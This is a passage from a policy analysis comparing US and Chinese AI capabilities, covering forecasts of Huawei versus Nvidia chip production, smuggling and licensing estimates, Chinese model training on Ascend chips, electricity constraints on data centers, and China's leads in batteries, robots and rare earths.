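After 2028 the ratio could fall much faster. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total capacity by 2030, and the share it devotes to HBM could rise from about 9 percent to more than 30 percent. In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, Chinese memory makers together start 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Some outside estimates put total wafer starts nearer 1.4 million a month.

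If Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level through 2030, its lead would fall to about 7 times. If its output doubled over those two years, the lead would be between 11 and 17 times. The absolute gap would keep growing as long as Nvidia's output rose by more than about 17 percent over the same period, which seems easy to achieve.

This calculation is much rougher than the ones for 2026 and 2028 because Huawei has published no specifications for the chip it will be making in 2030. The researchers assumed that performance would keep doubling with each generation. In September 2026, Huawei sped up its plans and is now aiming for a sevenfold gain over two generations. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for the faster plan and still forecasts that Huawei will remain around four years behind until 2030 in both chip performance and total compute produced, so the American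 lead would hardly shrink when measured in time.

If these forecasts are right and bargaining power depends on the ratio of yearly production, the US would lose little by waiting until 2028 to make a deal but could lose a lot by waiting from 2028 to 2030. Rhodium Group's scenarios follow a similar pattern, with the ratio of installed compute peaking in 2027 and then falling. If bargaining power instead depends on how many years ahead the US is, the US would lose little by waiting in either period.

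### Why Chinese factories are behind

Factories print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to draw very fine lines in a single exposure. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of them, and China cannot buy them. China's SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times to get finer lines, which slows production, raises costs and adds chances for error.

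JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*). Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work, below 50 percent on its 7 nm process, compared with 90 percent for TSMC.

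Epoch AI expects SMIC to reach at most the equivalent of a 5 nm process before the end of the decade. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20 percent. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm process for 2028 and a 1.4 nm one for 2029, so it should keep roughly twice SMIC's density throughout. Huawei has to get most of its planned gains by putting more silicon in each package, which adds parts that can fail.

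SMIC can make plenty of logic dies, so its problem is mostly quality. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. They expected SMIC to have three times that capacity on its advanced processes in 2026 and four times by 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories.

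Chinese HBM is scarce and about two generations behind the best. CXMT has the money to expand. Its shares rose almost 500 percent on their first day of trading in July 2026, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. CXMT could also shift more of its wafers to HBM, since few are used for it today. Patel and colleagues estimated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's capacity. The obstacle is the equipment that converts an ordinary memory line to HBM, especially the tools that drill and fill the vertical connections between stacked dies. In 2025, CXMT could still buy leading versions of some of these tools from Japanese suppliers.

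How fast the American lead shrinks after 2028 therefore depends partly on Japan and the other countries that make these tools. Tighter limits on the tools would slow the memory expansion behind the 2030 figure of 12 to 18 million.

### What could speed China up

Huawei's main long-term hope is to stack logic dies on top of each other, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area without shrinking them. It first used this method, which it calls LogicFolding, in a 2026 phone chip and reports a 54 percent gain in density. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process using 5 nm-class dies.

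Stacking suits China fairly well. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that align and bond the dies. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

Stacking is harder with large dies because they are much likelier to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that about half of all two-die stacks made from phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from the largest AI dies. These figures exclude bonding failures and the difficulty of cooling a chip that uses hundreds of watts. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser logic dies in 2028, which would increase its density advantage from twofold to nearly fourfold.

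A Chinese EUV machine would directly remove the limit on SMIC. Somala and Bye think China's efforts to build one probably won't succeed until after 2030, so none of the forecasts above include it. If the efforts succeeded earlier, the late-2020s estimates for China would be too low, although SMIC would still need time to learn to use the machine at scale.

Huawei also connects many more chips into one tightly linked system than Nvidia does. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips, all of which can exchange data with one another at full speed. Huawei already sells a 384-chip system and plans one with 8,192 chips for the end of 2026. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of 15,488 chips. At that scale, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a fast connection. Neighboring chips communicate quickly, but distant ones share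 links that can become congested, so performance depends a lot on how well the software places related work on nearby chips.

Larger clusters help China get more out of its chips, but they do not increase its supply. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centers in China. They estimated that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

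Announcements of large Chinese data centers need the same check against chip supply. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt site for Chinese chips and switched on part of it (James 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). Sixteen thousand Ascend chips draw an estimated 23 megawatts (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). At that rate, a full gigawatt would take about 700,000 chips, nearly half of Huawei's 2026 output. The government has also drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centers running on 80 percent Chinese chips, but limited chip production could keep it from meeting its 2028 target, according to James (2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*).

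### Why other forecasts differ

Estimates of Huawei's production have differed severalfold, even for years that were nearly over. In December 2025, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made a median forecast and a deliberately aggressive one in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

| Forecast | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Huawei chips in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
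| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |

Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, but its output seems to have nearly doubled. Their estimate of how many chips would be made with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's current figure of 240,000. They did not foresee how Huawei would get around the shortage. It designed a chip that did not need HBM, used up the rest of its stockpile and got more HBM from smugglers. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading language models. A forecast based on one bottleneck probably predicts what that bottleneck allows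 better than it predicts total output.

McGuire's aggressive case for 2025, which was double the highest public estimate of Huawei's plans, is now the ordinary estimate. Yet the conclusion about Huawei's share still holds. McGuire's aggressive case had Huawei producing 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and the median case had it producing 1 percent by 2027. Huawei's chip count went up, but Nvidia's total is so large that an extra half a million Ascends barely changes the ratio. By McGuire's calculation, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

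McGuire and Epoch AI also measure chips differently. McGuire's measure gives no extra weight to 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, which let a chip do more operations on the same silicon. Epoch AI's H100-equivalent counts 8-bit operations. By McGuire's measure, the new Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C it replaces, partly because Huawei shrank the logic dies, probably to get more working dies from each wafer. The 950 is also weaker in H100-equivalents, although it can run 8-bit arithmetic natively and the 910C cannot.

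The clearest evidence that the gap was closing came from Blablová and Rahman, who found in July 2025 that the best Western chip had gone from about ten times as powerful as the best Chinese one in 2018 to only three times as powerful by 2025. Their Chinese chip for 2025 was Huawei's 910C, though, and a later teardown of one found TSMC logic dies and South Korean memory, so some of the progress was Taiwanese and South Korean. Now that SMIC has to make the dies, Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027.

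Banks and market researchers tend instead to forecast how much of the Chinese market Chinese chipmakers will supply. Tom's Hardware collected several of these forecasts. Morgan Stanley expects the domestic AI chip market to reach $67 billion by 2030. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected Chinese suppliers to capture about half of the country's high-end market in 2026. Bernstein analysts thought that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall to about 8 percent, from 66 percent in 2024.

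Chinese firms' share of their home market can rise to 100 percent while China falls further behind in computing power. If the US bans all sales, Chinese firms supply the whole market, however few chips they make. Domestic share gives a negotiator some indication of how much China would suffer from losing American chips, but very little of how much compute it has. Shilov reported that in September 2026 Huawei paused its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

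### Chips that Huawei did not make

Comparing Nvidia with Huawei leaves out many other chips on both sides. ChinaTalk counted about 904,000 H100-equivalents made by Chinese companies, about 700,000 of them by Huawei and the rest by Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and several smaller firms. McGuire estimates that Google's chips alone added computing power equal to about a third of Nvidia's in 2025. Including every company would probably make the American lead in production slightly larger.

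The American lead is much smaller when imported chips are counted. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1, compared with 26 to 1 for Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2026. Both ratios can be right, because Nvidia sells worldwide and China has bought or smuggled many Nvidia chips.

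Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates. The first starts with court cases and news investigations of chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. These known cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, which the paper scales up by assuming that roughly a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each one sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's figure of about 450,000 falls within that range.

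About 480,000 of the 660,000 arrived in 2025. Applying ChinaTalk's conversion rates to SemiAnalysis's chip counts puts Huawei's entire output that year at around 550,000 H100-equivalents, so smuggling may have brought in nearly as much compute as China's largest AI chipmaker produced. Trade records are consistent with smuggling on this scale. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

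Licensed sales could matter even more, but so far they have mostly not happened. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had delivered none by the spring of 2026. American rules required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, but Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

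If the two governments removed these obstacles, the balance would change quickly. McGuire considered a case in which China bought 3 million H200s in a year. These would equal about 3 million H100s, more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026, and McGuire thought China could not make that much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage in compute to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on how many chips China wanted and how widely developers used 4-bit arithmetic.

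The compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, about a million H100-equivalents, is also hard to measure. ChinaTalk estimates between 600,000 and 1.8 million, a wide range because cloud companies don't publish who their customers are. The largest single source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. Rented chips are often the newest Nvidia models, so this part of China's supply improves as fast as America's. If the November 2026 rule on remote access ended all of this renting, China would lose more compute than Huawei is making this year.

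For now, American decisions about licenses, rentals and smuggling can change the ratio more than Chinese chip production can. If the American lead shrinks mainly because the US sells or leaks chips, it is not strictly a wasting advantage, since the US could stop the losses. That changes if Huawei reaches 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030. A sale of 3 million H200s would then add at most a quarter to what China could make itself, so the US would get much less in a negotiation by offering a license.

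### Chinese models on Huawei chips

Chinese developers can already do a lot with Huawei's chips. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s, and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of operation. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer, and the rest arrived at about 138 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed most of that input and could reuse the results, which makes the speed look better than it would on new text.

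CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a short item on a Chinese finance portal, puts the 950DT's throughput at 33 percent of an unnamed rival chip's for reading prompts and 42 percent for writing answers, so DeepSeek would need two or three Ascends to replace each rival chip. Cunningham independently estimated that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about three times the inference throughput of a 950DT. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July that its 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones.

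Training is harder because it needs more raw arithmetic and the chips must constantly exchange updates, so one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. Cunningham put Nvidia's advantage in training at eight to ten times per chip. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia.

Since then, the Chinese delivery company Meituan has trained a large model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham estimated that the training run needed about 10²⁵ operations, which the whole cluster could plausibly deliver in about 33 days. This is consistent with Meituan's account. LongCat is competent but performs below the leading models.

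Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is closer to the frontier, and training a similar model would take a little more than twice the computation. The final run would last around 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, compared with five days on the same number of GB300s. The final run may be only a fifth of the total work, since developers must also test designs and data. Cunningham concluded that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for most of a year, could support a program of this size.

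That is between 3 and 7 percent of the chips Huawei is making in 2026. China therefore makes enough chips to train models at this level, and the main obstacle for developers is keeping one huge Huawei cluster running reliably. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. But experience helps solve software and reliability problems, and export controls give Chinese developers more of it by pushing their work onto Huawei's chips, which is part of what Jensen Huang warned about.

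In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, possibly by 2027. If they are right, a threat to cut off American chips will worry DeepSeek less by then, even if Nvidia still makes 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

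## Measurements of China's lead in electricity and manufacturing

DeepSeek and other developers who move to Huawei's chips will need more electricity for the same work, and China generates far more of it than the US. Chinese power plants generated 10,575 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. American plants generated about 4,270 TWh, so China generated about 2.5 times as much, a difference of about 6,300 TWh.

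### Generating capacity and actual output

News reports usually compare capacity, the most power that all of a country's plants could produce at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026) reported that China added 543 GW in 2025. The US added 53 GW, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency.

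That ten-to-one ratio overstates China's lead for AI, because data centers draw power day and night and 315 GW of China's additions were solar. Chinese solar panels produced only about an eighth of their rated output over the year. Coal and gas plants, which can run at any hour, added about 93 GW, 75 percent more than in 2024, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). China's total electricity output rose by 4.8 percent, or about 484 TWh, which is as much as 55 GW of plants would produce running nonstop for a year.

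China added generating capacity more slowly in 2026. Capacity stood at 4,160 GW at the end of October, according to the Chinese business news item *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (Yicai, 2026), so China had added about 270 GW in ten months. CEEP-BIT, an energy research center in Beijing, reported additions of 398 GW for the same months of 2025. Wind additions held steady at about 70 GW, but solar additions roughly halved, partly because developers had hurried to finish projects before guaranteed prices for new ones ended in June 2025.

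Chinese power plants are also running less, averaging 2,406 hours from January to October, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Electricity output from larger producers rose by only 1.8 percent over the same period, though that figure leaves out most rooftop solar, so total output probably grew somewhat faster. Still, China is adding power plants faster than demand is growing, so its spare capacity is increasing.

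American output is now growing at a similar or faster rate. The EIA forecasts that it will rise 2.7 percent in 2026, to almost 4,390 TWh, and another 1.2 percent in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026). Power companies plan to add a record 86 GW of capacity in 2026, though 28 percent of that is batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

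One slow year is weak evidence that China's electricity lead is a wasting advantage. The government's power plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, calls for a grid that can absorb more than 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030. China already has about 2,040 GW, so it could reach that level by adding about 180 GW a year, less than half of what it added in 2025. In May, EIA (2026) counted 36 nuclear reactors under construction in China, with a total capacity of about 38.9 GW. At the rate Chinese reactors now run, these would supply about 35 GW on average.

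### How much data centers will need by 2030

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10,575 TWh | about 4,270 TWh |
| Growth in generation in 2026 | 1.8% (larger producers, January to October) | 2.7% (forecast for the year) |
| Data centers' share of demand growth, 2024 to 2030 | 6% | 38% |
| Data centers' share of total demand in 2030 | 2% | almost 7% |

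The last two rows are projections by BNEF, an energy research firm, reported in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. They show why the same technology is a national worry in the United States but a minor matter in China. If Chinese electricity use grows by a quarter by 2030, a 2 percent share would be about 260 TWh. Chinese consumption rose by nearly twice that in 2025 alone, to 10,400 TWh, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026).

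American forecasts differ a lot. BNEF's 7 percent would be about 300 TWh at today's consumption, or an average draw of roughly 35 GW. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, reviewed dozens of reports and concluded that AI will require 75 to 100 GW of new generation by 2030, most of it from natural gas. A grid needs more capacity than its average load, but no plausible reserve margin is large enough to account for the difference.

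AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI and an energy research institute project about 100 GW for AI worldwide in 2030 if growth continues at its 2025 rate. The US would host around 70 GW of that if it kept its 72 percent share of the world's AI compute.

### What slows American sites

Most of the delay comes from connecting data centers to the grid. Before a utility connects a large customer, it has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and it may have to build new ones. S&P Global reports that Dominion Energy, which serves the world's densest group of data centers, in Virginia, has 70 GW of connection requests pending. That figure has tripled since early 2025. In the busiest markets, the wait now exceeds six years.

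The 70 gigawatts in the queue is more than twice the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025, so Dominion's customers can't build all of it. Developers often apply for connections in several places for one project and keep whichever comes first. The queue is therefore good evidence that waits are long, but it doesn't reliably indicate future demand.

Generating capacity is also getting tight in some regions. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the area between New Jersey and Illinois, buys commitments from power plants years ahead. Its auction for 2028/2029 fell 6,831 megawatts (MW) short of what it needs for reliable service, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026).

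New gas plants would help, but only a few companies make large gas turbines, and they are fully booked for years. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, found that developers now plan enough gas plants to produce about as much electricity as their planned solar and wind farms, and they list turbine supply as one of the main obstacles. Gas and coal developers canceled only 1.5 GW of the 51.6 GW they had planned at the start of 2025, so turbine supply has delayed projects more than it has stopped them. Clean power developers canceled 13.1 GW of 281.7 GW.

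Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way to the chips, are scarce too. The Information reported that an OpenAI manager had almost considered assembling them in-house. The grid operator could supply only eight buildings at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years.

Permits pose a different risk, since a company that builds quickly may later be sued. Colossus 2 gets much of its power from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where its operator may have put them to get faster approval. In April 2026, civil rights and environmental groups sued, alleging that the turbines had no permits. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 turbines in satellite images in May, while state regulators had confirmed 46. The operator told the court that its data centers "cannot currently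 function" without the turbines.

### Will power cap American AI?

The argument that electricity would limit American AI was already common in 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted Goldman Sachs, which called the mismatch between AI's demand and the grid's decade-long building cycles a "critical bottleneck." It also cited David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, who said that nobody in China has to ask whether there is enough power. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest limit on American compute. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), a University of Washington essay, compares America's shortage of power with China's shortage of chips and cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the US will be 47 GW short by 2028.

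The main dissent is Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* Its argument is largely economic. *The real bottleneck*, a blog post by fullmetalresearcher that draws on the newsletter, summarizes it as the claim that companies spending enormous sums on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion and supplies 946 MW to its computers. Spread over five years, the capital cost is about $7.2 billion a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a year of continuous running would cost about $0.8 billion, roughly a tenth of the total annual cost. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total by about 10 percent. A company in that position can afford gas turbines, batteries and other equipment that an ordinary factory could not.

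Developments since mid-2024 favor Epoch's position, though the best objection to it is that money cannot buy turbines that nobody has made. The power capacity of the largest single AI site has doubled every ten months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 and then Abilene with about 824 MW. Abilene had 300 MW running in April.

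Abilene also seems to be running some months late. Its developers had expected 1.2 GW by mid-2026, though part of the shortfall may arise because Epoch AI's count leaves out cooling. So far, the shortage of power has raised costs, pushed projects toward places with spare power and delayed some of them, but it has not stopped growth.

American companies have other ways around the limit. The magazine Works in Progress argues that the US has no energy shortage and that the constraint is connecting new customers to the grid. Data centers are easier to connect if they reduce their demand when the grid is strained, and S&P Global reports that an Nvidia system cut power use by 25 percent at such times without interrupting critical work. Developers could also split a training run across many sites. Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expected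 companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

AI developers can also build abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract them. It calls the American lead in hosting compute fragile because constraints from grid capacity, permits and local politics are tightening in the United States. But Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment.

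The pessimists have a stronger case for the late 2020s than for today. The sites built so far used the easiest power first, including spare grid capacity, old industrial connections and available turbines. Adding 15 or 30 GW every year is a much larger job that nobody has done yet.

### Power per unit of compute at Horinger and Colossus 2

Chinese data centers don't have this problem, and we can work out how much extra electricity their chips need. Epoch AI estimates the power and compute of individual sites from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. Its figures cover *IT power*, the electricity used by the computers themselves.

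Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents for the site in Inner Mongolia, which works out to about 2.1 kilowatts (kW) per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kW each.

| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 340 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 276,000 | 1,112,000 |
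| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 1.2 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $47,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same compute. A gigawatt of IT power would run nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency but fewer than 500,000 at Horinger's. Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 percent a year, so Horinger's chips are a little under three years behind Colossus 2's in efficiency.

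Epoch AI expects the next building at Horinger to open in December 2026 and to need about 2 kW per H100-equivalent, much like the rest of the site. It expects the following building to add 135 MW and about 37,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, or more than 3.6 kW each. That building will use Ascend 950 chips, which do less arithmetic than the 910C chips they replace. H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so they probably understate how useful the building will be for running models.

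China's cheap electricity doesn't make up for this difference in cost. If Horinger pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and Colossus 2 pays 10, electricity for one H100-equivalent costs about $920 a year at Horinger and $750 at Colossus 2. Its hardware and buildings, spread over five years, cost about $15,800 a year at Horinger and $6,400 at Colossus 2. Even free electricity would cut Horinger's total cost by less than 6 percent.

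Huawei's Horinger site has taken longer to build than Colossus 2, despite abundant electricity. Huawei cleared the land in October 2023 and took 34 months to reach 170 MW. Colossus 2 reached 239 MW less than eight months after land clearing and 946 MW in less than sixteen, although it began beside an existing building.

### When spare electricity offsets weaker chips

The compute a country can add in a year is limited by the chips it can get or the power it can connect, whichever allows less. The power limit, in H100-equivalents, is the power it can connect divided by the power each H100-equivalent needs. Spare electricity is valuable only when power is the tighter limit, or would be if the country had more chips.

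In China, chip supply limits AI compute far more than electricity does, so adding generating capacity would not by itself add compute. Huawei's 2026 output of about 880,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 1.8 GW at Horinger's rate, or 16 TWh a year, which is about 3 percent of the growth in Chinese electricity output in 2025. All of that growth could power about 26 million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips, roughly thirty times the company's 2026 output.

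Spare power therefore makes up for the high electricity use of Huawei's chips, but not for their scarcity. It lets China run inefficient chips that an American company with a limited grid connection would not want.

A limit on American electricity would matter more, because American companies have the chips. The table below shows a simple case in which the US can connect only 15 GW of new IT power a year, roughly what it needs in 2026. It assumes that 72 percent of Nvidia's output goes to the US, and that this output reaches 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and 200 million in 2030. Power per H100-equivalent starts at Colossus 2's rate and falls as efficiency improves 40 percent a year. Huawei's output for 2030 is the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range.

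| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia compute going to the US (millions of H100-equivalents) | 17 | 72 | 144 |
| Power it needs | 14 GW | 31 GW | 32 GW |
| Compute the US can run with 15 GW (millions) | 17 | 35 | 68 |
| Huawei's output (millions) | 0.88 | 1 | 15 |
| American lead with no power limit | 19 times | 72 times | 10 times |
| American lead with a 15 GW limit | 19 times | 35 times | 4.5 times |

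Huawei's 2026 figure includes smuggled memory and its 2028 figure does not, which accounts for part of the jump in the lead between those years. Comparing the last two rows is more useful. The power limit halves the lead in both 2028 and 2030. The US is still far ahead in 2028 despite the limit, but by 2030 Chinese factories have already reduced the lead.

The chip trend affects the US–China balance much more than the power limit does. For electricity alone to bring the US level with Huawei in 2030, the limit would have to be about 3 GW a year, and New Carlisle alone already has more than 1 GW. If Huawei misses its 2030 output, the US would keep a large lead even with a severe power shortage. Huawei's 15 million H100-equivalents would draw about 32 GW at Horinger's rate, which the reactors China is now building could nearly cover.

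A power limit would also change what the US wants from a deal. Chips that American companies could not power would go elsewhere, and Nvidia would press harder for permission to sell them to China. China could connect them quickly. The 3 million H200s in McGuire's scenario would need about 3.7 GW at Colossus 1's power use per chip, or about 7 percent of the growth in China's electricity output in 2025. Spare power makes a chip license more valuable to China, so it should be willing to give up more for one.

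### Electrical equipment, batteries and robots

China's lead in manufacturing affects American data centers because both countries need the same electrical equipment. Chinese factories made 371 GW of power generation equipment in 2025, up 37.6 percent, and solar cells with a capacity of 833 GW. At full sun, those cells could produce nearly ten times as much power as all the capacity American companies plan to add in 2026. China also put about 320 million kilovolt-amperes of large transformers into service in 2025, so its own data centers are unlikely to wait long for them.

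American buyers have alternatives to China for some of this equipment. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimated in 2025 that imports supplied about 80 percent of America's large power transformers, but South Korea and Mexico are among the biggest sellers. Chinese transformers add a little to the supply, though The Information reported that one destined for a data center had to be rebuilt. A Chinese ban on transformer exports would lengthen American waits and raise prices, but it probably wouldn't stop construction.

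China has a stronger advantage in batteries. The International Energy Agency estimated that China made more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide in 2024. It makes nearly all lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are cheap and long-lasting and have become the usual choice for storing power on a grid.

The US is installing these batteries fast. It had 43.6 GW of grid batteries at the end of 2025 and added 8.3 GW in the first half of 2026, according to EIA (2026), and operators plan another 54 GW by the end of 2028. Batteries let AI sites use solar power at night and smooth out sudden changes in load. Colossus 2 has its own battery facility.

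If China stopped selling batteries, the ones already in American grids and data centers would keep working, so China could slow American growth but not shut anything down. AI chips also keep working after sales stop.

China's lead in robots is wide and still growing. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total, while the US installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Chinese makers supplied 57 percent of China's market that year, up from about 28 percent a decade earlier. The National Bureau of Statistics of China, which counts robots more broadly, reported that 773,000 were made in 2025, up 28 percent.

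A large stock of robots does little for AI training today. It would matter much more if AI systems became good enough to run factories with little human help, since China would have more machines for them to control. Goujon and colleagues argue more broadly that American policy has focused on chips, cloud computing and models and has neglected the lower layers of the technology stack where China is building its position. Of all the Chinese advantages measured here, the lead in robots looks the least likely to waste away.

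### Rare earths as a wasting advantage

China's lead in rare earths is its most immediate means of hurting the US, but that lead may be shrinking. Neodymium and praseodymium are used to make strong permanent magnets, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer heavy rare earths, keep the magnets working when hot. These magnets go into electric motors, robots, hard drives, missiles and some chipmaking machines.

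Rare-earth ores are fairly common. China's advantage is in separating the metals from one another, which takes hundreds of chemical steps, and in making magnets from them. The IEA estimated that China did 91 percent of the world's rare-earth refining in 2024 and made 94 percent of its sintered magnets, the strongest kind. China's share of magnet production was about half two decades earlier.

American and allied companies are now building plants, most of them with government money:

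| Company | Place | Planned magnet output per year | Stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAC | South Carolina | about 2,000 tonnes | opened in late 2025 |
| Neo Performance Materials | Estonia | 2,000 tonnes at first | opened in September 2025 |
| MP Materials | Texas | 10,000 tonnes, counting its first plant | commissioning from 2028 |
| Vulcan Elements | North Carolina | 10,000 tonnes | over several years from 2025 |

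If every plant reached full output, the four companies would make about 24,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets a year. That could replace around 40 percent of China's exports, which were about 58,000 tonnes in 2024. It would be enough for Western armed forces, which use a small part of the total, and for some carmakers and electronics companies. It would not replace the many magnets that reach the US inside finished motors and appliances.

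New magnet plants also need refined metal. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, the first commercial production of a heavy rare earth outside China in years, but the quantities are small. The IEA expected China's share of refining to fall to roughly three-quarters by 2030. That would reduce the ratio of China's refining to the rest of the world's from about 10 to 1 to about 3 to 1. A country that refines three-quarters of a metal can still cause severe shortages by withholding it.

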